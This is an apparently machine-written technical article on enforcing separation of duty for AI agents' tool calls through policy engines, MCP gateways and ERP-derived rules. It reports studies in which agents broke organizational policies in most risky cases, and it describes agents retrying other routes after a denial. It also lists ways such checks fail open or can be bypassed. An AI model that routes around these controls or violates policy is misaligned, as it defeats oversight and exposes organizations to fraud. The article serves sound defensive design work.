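# Checking separation of duty on each AI agent tool call with a runtime policy engine

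## Separation of duty and the authorization of tool calls

Separation of duty, which auditors usually call segregation of duties, requires different people to carry out the conflicting steps of a sensitive process. In the standard example, paying suppliers, one employee records an invoice and another sends the money. An employee who did both could invent an invoice and pay it into a private account without a colleague ever seeing the transaction. When the steps are separated, the same theft needs an accomplice, and Simon and Zurko (1997) point out in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* that a conspiracy of two runs a much higher risk of disclosure. The rule also helps catch honest mistakes. If a clerk types 48,000 instead of 4,800 and doesn't notice, the colleague who releases the payment has a chance to catch the error.

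Bookkeepers followed the principle long before computers. Simon and Zurko trace its use in computer security to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder listed "separation of privilege" among eight design principles for protecting information. Saltzer and Schroeder credited Roger Needham with observing that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one, because no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it.

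AI agents now do some of this clerical work. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a named function with given arguments. A company can route these calls through a policy engine, which is software that checks each request against written rules and returns a decision. This lets the company stop a call before it runs if it would break separation of duty.

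### The payment example

A finance department runs three agents. A1 and A2 act for an employee named Dana, and B1 acts for her colleague Omar. The agents have three tools: `edit_vendor` changes a supplier's record, including the bank account that receives its money; `enter_invoice` records a bill; `release_payment` sends the money. Invoice INV-7 is for 48,000 euros, from vendor V-12. The department has three conflict-of-duty rules, meaning rules that name actions one person may not both perform, often on the same object:

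- **R1:** Whoever entered an invoice may not release its payment.
- **R2:** Whoever edited a vendor record may not release payments to that vendor within 30 days, and whoever released a payment to a vendor may not edit its record within 30 days.
- **R3:** A payment above 10,000 euros needs approval by a second person who took no earlier part.

Without R1, Dana could enter a bill for goods that never arrived and then pay it. R2 guards against someone changing V-12's bank details to a private account and then paying a genuine bill. Releasing the payment first and then changing the details can have the same effect if the payment waits in a queue and picks up the account number only when the bank run starts. R3 requires another person to check large payments. Together, R1 and R3 mean that INV-7 needs at least three people, one to enter it, one to approve the payment and one to release it.

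### What a rule has to look at

Simon and Zurko classified the versions of separation of duty that earlier writers had proposed. The versions differ mainly in what a computer has to check.

Static rules restrict which permissions a person may hold. Under a static version of R1, nobody could hold permission both to enter invoices and to release payments. An administrator checks this only when granting permissions. But Simon and Zurko call the static form impractical because people often have good reasons to hold both permissions. Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, gives the example of a supervisor who covers for a clerk over lunch.

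Session rules let one person hold both permissions but forbid having both active at the same time. Dana would have to leave her invoice role before taking up her payment role. This does little to prevent a fraud carried out over two days, because she could use one role each day.

Object-based rules, which Simon and Zurko credit to Nash and Poland, forbid anyone from acting on an object they have already acted on. Dana may enter some invoices and pay others, but she may not do both for INV-7. Taken literally, the rule also stops her from correcting a typo in an invoice she entered, because the correction would be her second action on it.

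Simon and Zurko coined the name "history-based" for rules that depend on the person, the action and the object together. Such a rule forbids one person from performing all the actions of a task on the same object or group of related objects, but allows harmless repetition. R1, R2 and R3 are all history-based.

Clark and Wilson's 1987 paper on commercial security made separation of duty one of its two main mechanisms against fraud and error. An administrator had to work out by hand a fixed list of who may do what. Sandhu reports that Clark and Wilson thought dynamic separation of duty, in which a permission depends on what someone has already done, was so difficult that it should be optional at most.

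*Transaction control expressions for separation of duties* (Sandhu, 1988) describes a mechanism that gives each object an expression listing the permitted steps. The expression turns into a history as people carry out the steps. Sandhu's 1990 paper uses the example of a cheque that a clerk prepares, a supervisor approves and a clerk issues, with a different person required for each step. After Tom prepares the cheque and Dick approves it, the record holds both names and one remaining step, "issue", which is open to any clerk. Tom is a clerk, but the system rejects any attempt he makes to issue this cheque because he prepared it. He can still issue cheques that other clerks prepared.

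Simon and Zurko generalized the record into a table with three dimensions. Let H(p, a, t) = 1 if person p has performed action a on object t, and 0 otherwise. R1 then becomes a single lookup:

refuse `release_payment` on invoice i by person p if H(p, `enter_invoice`, i) = 1.

A table of ones and zeros is not enough for R2, which also needs dates and a link from the invoice to its vendor. Sandhu dealt with this kind of link. In his example, a supervisor who created an account should not approve cheques for it, and the account's own record contains the supervisor's name. But his scheme leaves repeatable steps such as debits and credits out of an account's record, since an account can collect hundreds of them. Vendor edits are also repeatable, so R2 needs an action history, a stored record of who did what to which object and when, going back at least 30 days.

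### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. The model receives a task and a list of tools, and it outputs either text or a proposed tool call. The model cannot run anything itself, so the surrounding software reads the proposal, runs the function and returns the result to the model, which may then propose another call. One instruction, such as "pay this week's supplier bills", can set off a long series of calls that no human reviews. The software can check each call after the model proposes it and before the function runs.

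Many agents make these calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared message format that Anthropic introduced in 2024, as the Agentic AI Foundation recounts, to connect AI applications with external systems. The current version dates from 28 July 2026, and Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the target for the next. The application that contains the model runs a client, and the tools sit behind a server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lays out the exchange: the client fetches the list of tools, the model selects one, the client sends a `tools/call` request, the server returns a result, and the client passes that result to the model. A request to pay INV-7 would look like this, apart from some metadata:

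```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "release_payment",
    "arguments": { "invoice_id": "INV-7" }
  }
}
```

The metadata covers the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities. In the sample request that Model Context Protocol (2026) published with the release, the client's identity is "my-app", which is the name of a program, not a person. The body of the request above does not include INV-7's amount or vendor, the employee who entered it, or the employee the agent is working for.

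Information about earlier calls is also missing. MCP has no protocol-level session, so a server cannot tell from the connection that one call follows another. A session rule therefore cannot rely on the protocol to identify the session, and a check of R1 needs another source of information about the earlier `enter_invoice` call.

The specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call. This does not ensure separation of duty, because that human is often the agent's own user. If A1 enters INV-7 and Dana then approves A2's proposal to pay it, the department has followed the recommendation but still broken R1.

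### One call from proposal to decision

A runtime check has three parts. The enforcement point intercepts the tool call, queries the policy engine and carries out its decision. The policy engine, also called the policy decision point, evaluates the rules. Attribute sources supply the facts the rules need and can be any trusted store, such as a staff directory, the invoice database or the action history.

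The term "attribute" comes from attribute-based access control (ABAC), which Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues define for United States federal agencies in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*. An ABAC system decides a request by evaluating attributes of the subject, the object, the operation and sometimes the environment against policy. For INV-7, the subject is an agent together with the person it acts for. The object is the invoice, with its amount, vendor and history, and the operation is `release_payment`. The environment includes today's date, which R2 needs.

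Suppose that A1 entered INV-7 on Monday, and that on Thursday A2 sets out to pay it.

1. A2's model proposes `release_payment` for INV-7, and the client sends the call.
2. The enforcement point intercepts the call before it reaches the payment tool. A2's credentials, checked against a register of agents, establish that A2 acts for Dana.
3. The attribute sources supply the rest: INV-7 is for 48,000 euros and comes from V-12, A1 entered it on Monday for Dana, nobody has edited V-12 in the past 30 days, and there is no approval on file.
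4. The policy engine evaluates the rules. Dana entered the invoice and Dana is now asking to pay it, so R1 applies and the engine returns a denial.
5. The enforcement point blocks the call and sends the refusal back to the model as the result. The payment tool never receives the request.

The loop continues after a refusal. MCP has a class of error messages meant to let a model correct itself and retry with different arguments. This is useful when a date has the wrong format, but it also means that after a denial under R1 the model may try another way to get the bill paid, so the check must cover those routes too.

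If B1 proposes the same payment for Omar, the call satisfies R1 and R2 but not R3, because the sum is above 10,000 euros and nobody has approved it. The engine can then return an obligation, a condition that the enforcement point must fulfil before the call runs. Here the condition is approval from someone other than Dana and Omar.

### Counting people, not agents

The engine refused the payment on Thursday because it traced both agents to Dana, a step that is easy to leave out. The history shows that A1 entered the invoice, and the new request comes from A2. An engine that compares only agent identifiers would allow the payment because the identifiers differ, and Dana would pay an invoice that she entered herself.

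The comparison has to run on the responsible person, the human on whose behalf an agent acts and who answers for its actions under the rule. Write resp(a) for the responsible person of agent a, so that resp(A1) = resp(A2) = Dana and resp(B1) = Omar. R1 then reads:

refuse `release_payment` on invoice i by agent a if some agent b entered i and resp(b) = resp(a).

Simon and Zurko described the same problem long before AI agents. One user of a computer system may have several principals, their term for authenticated identities, and they insist that duties must be separated "between users, not just principals". Their toolkit, Adage, groups a user's principals under one "actor". However, Adage cannot be certain that it has linked every principal to the right user, and administrators must establish that by other means. A policy engine for agents has the same limit. If someone registers A2 under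 Omar's name by mistake, the engine will apply R1 correctly but to the wrong person.

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measures how adding agents changes the distribution of power in three coding agents, Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI. For each of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace, the paper identifies the smallest groups of participants that could bring it about. It uses the term authority replication when an added agent can do alone what an existing agent could already do alone, and authority separation when the added agent's participation becomes necessary. Only separation raises the number of participants who must act together. Replication was common. In the Codex mode that asks the user for approval, the main assistant scores 0.764 on a scale where 1 means the power to bring about every outcome alone, and the child agents it spawns score the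 same. Going from two such agents to twenty would let Dana get more work done but would not make INV-7 safer.

Their count still differs from the one that R1 to R3 need, because a participant in *AuthorityLens* can be a human or a language model. Codex has one mode in which the user reviews requests and another in which a second model does. Both get the same separation score, with 279 of 597 achievable outcomes requiring two participants. If only people are counted, the number required is one in both modes, assuming that the assistant works for the user who approves its requests. Chen and colleagues' measure suits their question, since either kind of reviewer may stop an assistant that has gone wrong. It is the wrong measure against fraud by Dana, because she could approve a request herself or have another of her agents approve it, without recruiting an accomplice.

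In 1990, Sandhu considered whether separation of duty should apply to programmers when programs, rather than clerks, decide whether to approve a payment. Some held that dividing the steps was then pointless, provided that the programmer did not also run the program. Sandhu wanted to keep three separate programs and forbid any one programmer to modify all three. For agents, it seems better to count Dana than a programmer, because no programmer coded the decision to pay INV-7, which came from her instruction and a model's output. But Sandhu's concern still applies, because an administrator who can rewrite the instructions of both A1 and B1 could have one agent enter a false invoice and the other release its payment, and the history would show only Dana and Omar. R1 and R2 would not catch this, and R3 would do so only if the approver noticed something wrong. A static rule is reasonable in this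 case: people who configure the agents should have no permission to use the payment tools, and no agent should act in their name.

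## Where the check sits and what it can see

The engine could refuse A2's payment on Thursday only because the call passed through the enforcement point and the request included the fact that Dana had entered INV-7. Both conditions depend on where a company puts the check.

### Four positions for the enforcement point

The position closest to the model is a hook in the agent framework, the program that runs the agent's loop. In a HackerNoon demonstration, a hook added to the OpenClaw framework sends a request to an external policy engine just before any tool runs. Classmethod's *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies* shows another framework, Strands Agents, also evaluating policies before each call. A hook catches every call its own framework makes, including calls to local functions that don't use the network. It does not catch a script that uses the same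 payment credentials, or a copy of A2 running without the hook. The user's name in the request normally comes from the surrounding program, so anyone who can edit that program can change the name. If the hook crashes, the framework's error handling determines whether the tool runs.

An MCP gateway is a server between many agents and their tools. Amazon Web Services (AWS) includes one in Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a policy engine that checks all agent traffic through the gateway. The engine runs outside the agent's code, so rewriting A2 does not remove the check. The gateway can also verify a signed token that identifies the caller. But the check covers only traffic that goes through the gateway. If A2 also holds a password for the payment system, it can call that system directly, so the payment tool has to reject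 every caller except the gateway. If the gateway goes down, calls that have no other route stop.

A proxy beside the agent is a separate process that receives the agent's network traffic. It catches calls to remote tools but misses functions that run inside the agent's own process. It can verify the same tokens as a gateway. The agentgateway proxy, for instance, validates them and can restrict access by their contents. If the proxy crashes, calls stop if the network rules make it the only way out. If the agent only has a setting that points to the proxy, someone can change the setting and reach the payment system directly.

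The payment application can also make the check itself. The check then covers every route to the payment, including a person clicking a button on a web form, and the application can read the invoice record directly. If the check runs inside the payment transaction, an outage stops both. The weakness is that the application may not know which user is behind a call. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* lists as a common mistake losing the user's identity on the way, so that every call runs with the agent's permissions. If all agents share one account, the same "person" appears to enter and release every invoice, and R1 blocks Omar along with Dana. Giving each agent its own account makes Dana's two agents look like two people.

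For R1 to R3, the best arrangement is probably a gateway that verifies the person, together with a payment application that accepts agent calls only from the gateway and repeats the check against its own records.

### The request for INV-7, field by field

AgentCore's documented format shows what a gateway knows before anyone adds further data. According to AWS's *Policy Overview*, the gateway builds each authorization request from the MCP tool call and a JSON Web Token, a signed set of statements, called claims, about the caller. The request then goes to an engine that evaluates rules in Cedar, AWS's open-source policy language. With invented identifiers, A2's request would look like this:

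```text
principal  AgentCore::OAuthUser::"dana"
           tags: { "agent_id": "A2", "role": "accounts_payable" }
action     AgentCore::Action::"Payments___release_payment"
resource   AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:aws:...:gateway/finance"
context    { "input": { "invoice_id": "INV-7" } }
```

The principal comes from the token's `sub` claim, and the other claims become tags. The action is the tool's name, and the context holds its arguments. The resource is the gateway, not the invoice, so INV-7 appears only as a string in the arguments.

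| Field | Value | Source | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible person | Dana | `sub` claim in the token | Verified by signature |
| Agent | A2 | Another claim in the token | Verified, if the identity provider sets it |
| Tool | `release_payment` | Model's output | Unverified, but it is the tool that will run |
| Arguments | INV-7 | Model's output | Unverified, but it is the value the tool will receive |
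| Object attributes | 48,000 euros, V-12, entered by Dana | Invoice database | Reliable if the record is, but absent from the standard request |
| Session | An identifier | Calling application | Chosen by the caller, tied to the verified identity |

The first row holds only if A2 presents a token issued on Dana's behalf. A program can also obtain a token for itself, and then the `sub` claim identifies the program. AgentCore also accepts callers who sign in with an AWS account identity instead of a token. Their requests contain the account's identifier and no tags, according to AWS's *Schema constraints*. The engine then has to look up the person responsible for A2 in the register of agents.

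The model chooses the tool and its arguments, but the engine can check them safely because they are what will run. If the model writes INV-8 by mistake, the engine checks INV-8 and the tool pays INV-8. The check is unreliable when an argument only states a fact and the tool doesn't act on it. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a rule that lets a user named John make refunds when the `amount` argument is below 500 dollars. This works if the tool refunds the amount in the argument. Suppose the finance department added an `amount` argument to `release_payment` so that the engine could apply R3, but the tool still paid the sum in the invoice record. If the model filled in 9,000 for an invoice of 48,000, the engine would treat the payment as under the 10,000-euro limit and the tool would pay 48,000.

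R1 depends on who entered the invoice, and the standard request has no field for that. AWS limits the context to the tool's declared inputs, although newer AWS pages also mention a clock, and it does not let policies define new kinds of objects. The operator can supply the missing fact through a request interceptor, a function that the gateway runs on each incoming call. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) explains that the interceptor runs before the Cedar policies, so it can look up INV-7 and add `entered_by` to the request. Because of the limit on context, the tool would apparently have to declare `entered_by` as an input. The model could then fill it in too, so the interceptor must always set the value, even if one is already there. The interceptor receives the caller's token only if the operator turns on `passRequestHeaders`,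 which is off by default according to AWS's *Configuration*.

AgentCore can also use facts from earlier in a session. In an AWS example, a policy permits a transfer only to an account that a balance lookup returned within the past hour. But the calling application chooses the session identifier. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* explains that the gateway ties the identifier to the caller's verified identity, so two people who send the same one get separate histories. The same person can still start a new session with an empty history. On a gateway without authentication, everyone who sends the same identifier shares one history, and AWS calls session rules on such a gateway "advisory only". According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, each condition can cover only the past 24 hours. A session rule checked on Thursday would therefore miss Monday's entry of INV-7, so R1 still needs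 a separate action history.

### When the deciding fact is missing

A policy that denies a call only when a particular fact is present will allow the call when that fact is missing. *Policy-Driven Authorization for AI Agents with Kyverno and AWS AgentCore* (Kotamraju, 2026) gives a sample policy for the Kyverno policy engine, meant to block deletions in production. The policy reads the environment from a request header and treats a missing header as empty text. It denies a deletion if the environment is "prod" or "production" and allows everything else. If the interceptor fails to send the header, the policy therefore allows a deletion in production.

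R1 has the same problem when someone writes it as "refuse if `entered_by` is Dana". An empty value is not Dana, so the payment passes. Denying by default does not help, because another rule already permits finance staff to release payments. A safer version permits the payment only if `entered_by` is present and is someone other than Dana, so a failed lookup leads to a refusal.

*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) measures how often agents break rules because of facts they cannot see. In one case, a user asks an assistant to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer, David Liu. One of the folder's three files, the "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay guidance that only HR and managers may read. Neither the file's name nor the folder listing shows this.

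The benchmark has 60 such cases in eight categories and 60 safe cases for comparison. Wu and Gong ran five models on all of them, under a prompt that told the models to be proactive and not ask unnecessary questions, and had people review all 600 transcripts. Each model broke a rule in 90 to 98 percent of the risky cases. When the prompt also included the organization's general rules, but no facts about particular files or people, the overall rate fell from 95.3 to 40.7 percent. With those rules, the rate ranged from 25 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85 percent for GPT-5.4 nano. Wu and Gong acknowledge that their prompt probably raised the violation rates. All the cases involve office email and file sharing, so the figures don't measure how often A2 would break R1.

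Wu and Gong then gave the missing facts to a separate enforcement layer, Sentinel. It keeps a graph of people, documents, projects and groups, with attributes such as who may read each document. When an agent proposes to send a file, Sentinel adds that transfer to a temporary copy of the graph and checks the result against seven conditions. It then allows the call, blocks it or asks for clarification. Sentinel classified 93.0 percent of the transcripts correctly. A filter that searched the visible text for signs such as salary terms and sums of money classified 68.8 percent correctly and found only 40 percent of the violations.

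Wu and Gong also define how much an engine could catch at best. Let F(v) be the facts needed to detect a violation v, let K be the facts the engine has, and let V be the set of violations. Then:

coverage = |{v ∈ V : F(v) ⊆ K}| / |V|

This is an upper bound on the share of violations the engine can reliably detect. For A2's call, F(v) consists of the facts that Dana entered INV-7 and that A2 acts for Dana. If the engine lacks either fact, a better-written R1 will not help it reliably detect the violation.

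To test how missing facts affect enforcement, Wu and Gong removed people and documents from Sentinel's graph at random. Sentinel caught 86.8 percent of violations with 90 percent of the graph left, and 51.6 percent with half of it. They conclude that missing facts limit enforcement more than the quality of the rules does. Their main evaluation only partly supports this, because Sentinel had the complete graph there and still missed 37 of 304 violations that its conditions did not cover. The removal test counted results differently and started from a detection rate of 100 percent.

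### Gates that read the business record

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested a simpler way to supply the facts. Their gates are small functions that read a proposed tool call and the current database, then allow or reject the call. The tests used the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customers' requests. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed call, even one the written policy forbids. With gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old model, 78 percent of the failures left the database wrong without an error message.

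Four gates raised the share of successful trials from 29.6 to 42.0 percent, with 250 trials in each condition. A repeat with 750 trials per condition found nearly the same gain. The newer gpt-5.2 improved from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test. They also used the same tasks to write and test the gates, so the gain could be smaller on new ones.

Almost all of the improvement came from a gate that checks whether a reservation may be cancelled. All 161 of its refusals were correct. The baggage gate also follows fixed rules and gives the same answer every time for the same request, but only 2 of its 42 refusals were correct.

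In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gates handled it correctly in all 16 trials, while agents without them did so in at most one of 16. The gate checks the reservation record rather than what the customer says. For the same reason, if the engine reads the invoice record, Dana could not get past R1 by telling A2 that Omar had entered INV-7.

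Gates did not help with the benchmark's retail tasks, where the tools already refuse forbidden changes. Success fell from 62.5 to 57.8 percent. The drop is small enough to be chance, although a mistake in one gate explains much of it. Reddy and colleagues advise leaving out redundant gates or putting the rule in the tool itself. That advice favours checking R1 inside the payment application, as long as the application knows which person is behind the call.

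### Denials, outages and malformed replies

AgentCore denies by default. A call runs only if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it, and AWS notes that an engine with no policies denies everything. AWS also describes a test mode, `LOG_ONLY`, in which the engine records whether it would allow each call but does not enforce the decision. Operators can apply the same setting to a single rule. If a company tests R1 this way and forgets to switch it to `ENFORCE`, the engine will log denials while Dana's payments still go through.

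When the engine does not respond, the enforcement point must either block the call (failing closed) or let it run (failing open). The AgentCore overview does not specify which happens, so a company should find out before it relies on the gateway. AWS does document some smaller failures for rules that use session history. A request without a session identifier gets an error that stops the call, and so does the next request in an open session after someone adds or changes such a rule. If the gateway lacks permission to obtain an identity token, AWS writes that "temporal policy enforcement fails", which could mean that calls stop or that they run unchecked.

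Reddy and colleagues let a call proceed if a gate crashes (failing open), so that bugs in the gates would not block legitimate calls. That is reasonable in an experiment but wrong for payments. A late payment usually costs far less than 48,000 euros sent to a fraudster, and anyone who could make the database lookup fail could switch off R1.

A badly formatted reply could also turn a denial into an allow. An interceptor lets a call continue by returning a field named `transformedGatewayRequest` and stops it by returning `transformedGatewayResponse`. Kotamraju warns that if a denial contains both, the gateway may ignore the denial and run the call. But according to AWS's *Types of interceptors*, the gateway returns the response immediately, even if the reply also includes a request. Kotamraju may have seen different behaviour in practice. Returning only the response is safe whichever account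 is correct.

Two other mistakes look more dangerous under the documented format. If the interceptor decides to deny a call but leaves out `transformedGatewayResponse`, the gateway receives no instruction to stop, so the call would presumably continue to the policy engine and then to the tool. If a developer puts the check in a response interceptor, it runs after the tool has finished, so A2 would receive a refusal for a payment that had already gone out. The finance department can test for both mistakes by having A2 attempt a forbidden payment in a test system and then looking in the payment application's records, because an error message to the agent does not prove that the tool never ran.

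## Turning ERP segregation-of-duties rules into tool-call rules

A finance department that wants rules like R1 and R2 for its agents may already have them in its enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, the software that holds accounts, purchases and payroll. SAP and Oracle sell ERP systems with libraries of such rules. The rules refer to screens and permissions for human users, so someone has to translate them before a policy engine can apply them to tool calls.

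### How ERP products store the rules

SAP's *Building a Rule Set* describes the rule format that SAP Access Control uses. The main entry is a risk, such as one person being able to change supplier records and start payment runs. A separation-of-duty risk combines two or more business functions. Each function lists the actions that carry it out and the permissions those actions need. An action can be a transaction code (a short code that opens an SAP screen), a web application or an OData service, which other programs can call.

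Permissions matter because one screen may let some people change data and others only view it. For instance, transaction FBZ0 opens a payment proposal, the list of items due for payment. According to SAP's support article *ARA*, permission value 12 lets a user edit the proposal and value 13 lets a user view it. The standard rule set included both values, and the article raises the question of whether viewing a proposal is a risk.

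SAP's software expands each risk into rules, with one rule for each combination of one action from each function. In SAP's example, risk P086 has three functions with 21, 46 and 34 actions, which makes 21 × 46 × 34 × 3 = 98,532 rules on three systems. The libraries contain far fewer risks than rules. The *AAG Risk Ruleset for SAP S/4* from Saviynt, an access-governance software vendor, has more than 240 risks.

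Oracle's format is similar. Oracle calls roles and privileges "access points" and groups related ones into an "entitlement", which serves roughly the same purpose as an SAP function (Christie, 2026, *Using Advanced Controls*). An administrator places filters one above another to mean "and", or side by side to mean "or".

### From "could do" to "did do"

These checks correspond to static separation of duty because they are based on the permissions a user holds. An older SAP definition describes a risk as actions that, when available to a single user, "create the possibility of error or irregularity". If Dana held both permissions in R1, she would appear in the report even if she had never used either.

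Compact's *The lessons learned from did-do analytics on SAP* calls this "can-do" analysis and contrasts it with "did-do" analysis, which examines what people actually did. A simple did-do analysis finds everyone who has performed both steps, even on different documents, while a stricter one finds only people who performed both on the same document. If Dana entered INV-6 and paid INV-7, which Omar had entered, only the simple analysis would list her. In Compact's illustration, 2,000 people could create both a purchase order and an invoice, but only one had broken the rule, on a few documents.

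SAP can also send an alert after someone uses two conflicting transactions. Mastering SAP's *Monitor Alerts in Risk Analysis and Remediation* gives the example of one person running both ME21N, which creates a purchase order, and MIGO, which records a movement of goods. But the alerts draw on usage records, and Mastering SAP's *Enhanced Alerts in SAP Access Control 10.x* notes that these do not show what the person changed. Compact likewise cautions that a usage record may only mean someone opened a screen by accident or out of curiosity.

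A did-do report arrives after the money has gone. The runtime check asks whether the proposed call would make the same person have done both steps. It refuses a call c if the action history contains an earlier action e that meets four conditions:

- the responsible person is the same for e and c;
- the function of e conflicts with the function of c;
- e and c concern the same object, or objects that the rule links;
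- e took place within the rule's time window.

The engine can look up each action's function when a call arrives, so it does not need SAP's list of combinations. P086 would need (21 + 46 + 34) × 3 = 303 entries in a lookup table instead of 98,532 rules. Because P086 has three functions, the engine would refuse any call that would complete all three for the same person.

### R1 and R2 as tool-call rules

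In a traditional SAP system, transaction XK02 changes a vendor record, FB60 enters an invoice and F110 starts a payment run. Oracle's corresponding privileges for the first two are Maintain Supplier and Create Payables Invoices. The table shows how pairs of SAP transactions become rules for the agents' tools.

| Rule | ERP check flags a person with | Runtime check refuses | If the same person earlier used | On | Within |
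|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | FB60 and F110 | `release_payment` | `enter_invoice` | The same invoice | Any period |
| R2, edit first | XK02 and F110 | `release_payment` | `edit_vendor` | The invoice's vendor | 30 days |
| R2, payment first | XK02 and F110 | `edit_vendor` | `release_payment` | The same vendor | 30 days |

R2 takes up two rows, one for each order in which the tools can be called, because the ERP pair doesn't specify an order. R1 needs only one row because `release_payment` requires the number of an existing invoice. F110 can pay many invoices in one run, while `release_payment` pays one. If the department gave its agents a tool that started a whole payment run, the engine would have to check every invoice in it.

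Compact recommends collecting at least three months of changes to vendor and other master data, or even the whole previous year, because an analysis of a single month misses conflicts with earlier changes. Under R2, Dana could change V-12's bank account and release a payment to V-12 31 days later. A longer time window would catch this, but it would also block her payments to V-12 for longer after an honest edit.

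Translating the rules can also reveal that one is missing. RF SUNY, the research foundation of the State University of New York, separates editing suppliers from making payments, creating invoices and creating purchase orders. R1 and R2 allow Dana to put her own account number in V-12's record and then enter a false invoice from V-12. Omar could release the payment without knowing that the account number had changed or that the invoice was false, and below 10,000 euros R3 would not require anyone else to check the payment. A rule against the same person using `edit_vendor` and `enter_invoice` for one vendor would close this gap.

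### When tools and functions do not match

The table assumes that each tool performs one function. If the department added `pay_bill`, which records an invoice and pays it in a single call, the engine would find no earlier entry for the invoice, and R1 as written in the table would allow the call. The engine therefore must compare a call's functions with each other as well as with the history. It would then refuse every `pay_bill` call under R1, so the department would do better to split the tool in two. Oracle has the same problem with roles, and Christie describes a checkbox that shows conflicts within a single role.

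A function may also be available through several tools. Compact gives an SAP example in which one conflict has eight combinations, because users can create or change vendor records, create or change invoices, and handle those invoices in either of two modules. Companies also write their own transaction codes, and Compact reports that these are sometimes missing from the rule set. Some people create documents through workflow tools or web apps without having access to the SAP transaction.

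For agents, the equivalent is a new tool such as `import_invoices`, which loads invoices from a spreadsheet. If nobody lists it under invoice entry, Dana could import INV-7 through A1 and pay it through A2. The safest default is to refuse any tool missing from the lookup table. The history should record the function as well as the tool's name, so an imported invoice counts as an entered one.

Some tools perform different functions depending on their arguments. `edit_vendor` might change a telephone number or a bank account. Compact rates a change of address as low risk and a change of bank account as high risk, and suggests reporting only changes to important fields such as bank details and payment terms. The department could narrow R2 in the same way:

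| Call | Function | R2 applies |
|---|---|---|
| `edit_vendor` with a new telephone number | Maintain contact details | No |
| `edit_vendor` with a new bank account | Maintain payment details | Yes |
| `edit_vendor` with both | Both functions | Yes |
| `edit_vendor` with an unrecognized field | Treated as payment details | Yes |

The last row prevents a software update from creating a gap in the rules. If an update added a field for a second bank account to the vendor system, R2 would cover it before anyone updated the table.

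### Company codes and business units

Large corporate groups often separate duties by company code, SAP's identifier for a legal entity with its own accounts. SAP's *Organization Rules* describes a shared service centre whose staff both process invoices and make payments, but never for the same part of the organization. A simple access check would flag all of them, but an organization rule filters out these false alarms. Oracle has a "Within Same Business Unit" condition for the same purpose.

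R1 does not need such a condition at runtime because it already requires both actions to be on the same invoice, and an invoice normally belongs to one company code. If Dana enters invoices for company 1000 and pays invoices for company 2000, the engine will not find a conflict.

Adding a company code to R2 could weaken it. Suppose companies 1000 and 2000 share V-12's record, including its bank account. Dana changes the account while working for company 1000 and then releases a payment to V-12 for company 2000. If R2 applied only within one company code, it would allow the payment even though the money would go to the account she had just entered. The rule should compare vendor records and use the company code only where the companies keep separate bank details for the vendor.

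Missing values can also cause a filter to hide conflicts. Christie warns that Oracle's "Does not contain" condition leaves out records with no value in the field. An administrator who uses it to exclude one asset book also excludes every record without an asset book, along with any conflicts in those records. A runtime rule that depends on company code should treat a missing code like a missing `entered_by` and refuse the call.

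### Accepted conflicts and mitigating controls

Compact notes that a local finance department may have only a few staff, which can be too few to separate every duty. Nagarro, which sells access-control software for SAP, says companies sometimes accept conflicts for key employees to keep work moving. The company then uses a mitigating control, a further check meant to limit the accepted risk. This is often a report that a manager reviews regularly. The control can fail if the manager stops reading the report, so SAP can send an alert when the person responsible has not run it on time.

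A runtime engine can treat an accepted conflict as a limited exception. Suppose Dana is the only finance employee at a small branch with company code 2000. The exception could look like this:

```text
rule       R1
person     Dana
scope      company code 2000
limit      500 euros per invoice, 2,000 euros per month
review     finance director, every 7 days
reason     only finance employee at the branch
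expires    31 December 2026
```

When R1 would refuse a payment by Dana, the engine looks for an exception that covers it. If it finds one and the last review was within the past seven days, it allows the payment with an obligation to add it to the director's list. If the review is late, R1 applies and the engine refuses the payment. The monthly limit stops Dana from splitting a large bill into many small invoices. INV-7 is far outside the exception.

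C1's *Access conflicts*, the documentation for an access-management product, describes a similar rule for access rights. The rule can flag someone who holds a sensitive permission but lacks the safeguard that should go with it, such as write access to a production database without membership of a security-approved group. C1 also requires a reason when an administrator exempts a conflict. The exception for Dana goes further by checking that the review took place, because permission to rely on a review is of little use if nobody does the review.

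A later review may uncover fraud too late to recover the money. That risk is tolerable for a 500-euro bill, but for larger sums the exception should require another person's approval before payment.

The runtime check can serve as a mitigating control. Compact suggests using did-do results to show auditors that a worrying can-do finding led to few actual breaches. A check that blocks the second step gives a stronger reason for letting Dana keep both permissions, unless she can also release payments through a web form that the check does not cover.

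### False alarms and missed conflicts

The can-do check raises false alarms about access that people never use, or that lets them do less than its name suggests. In one support case, an SAP customer objected that several standard risks included FBL5N, a transaction that only displays data. *Using Microsoft Office in Analyzing SAP SoD and Beyond* notes that a company may restrict a "create vendor" transaction to displaying records, while the analysis still treats the user as able to create vendors. A runtime check avoids both errors if the history records completed changes instead of opened screens.

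It also produces false alarms. Compact finds that many apparent breaches in SAP come from system accounts such as WF-BATCH, which post documents on behalf of other people or programs. R1 would block payments made this way even when two employees were behind the steps, as it would with agents that share one account. The history should therefore record the real people. Exempting the account would hide any invoice that one person had both entered and paid through it.

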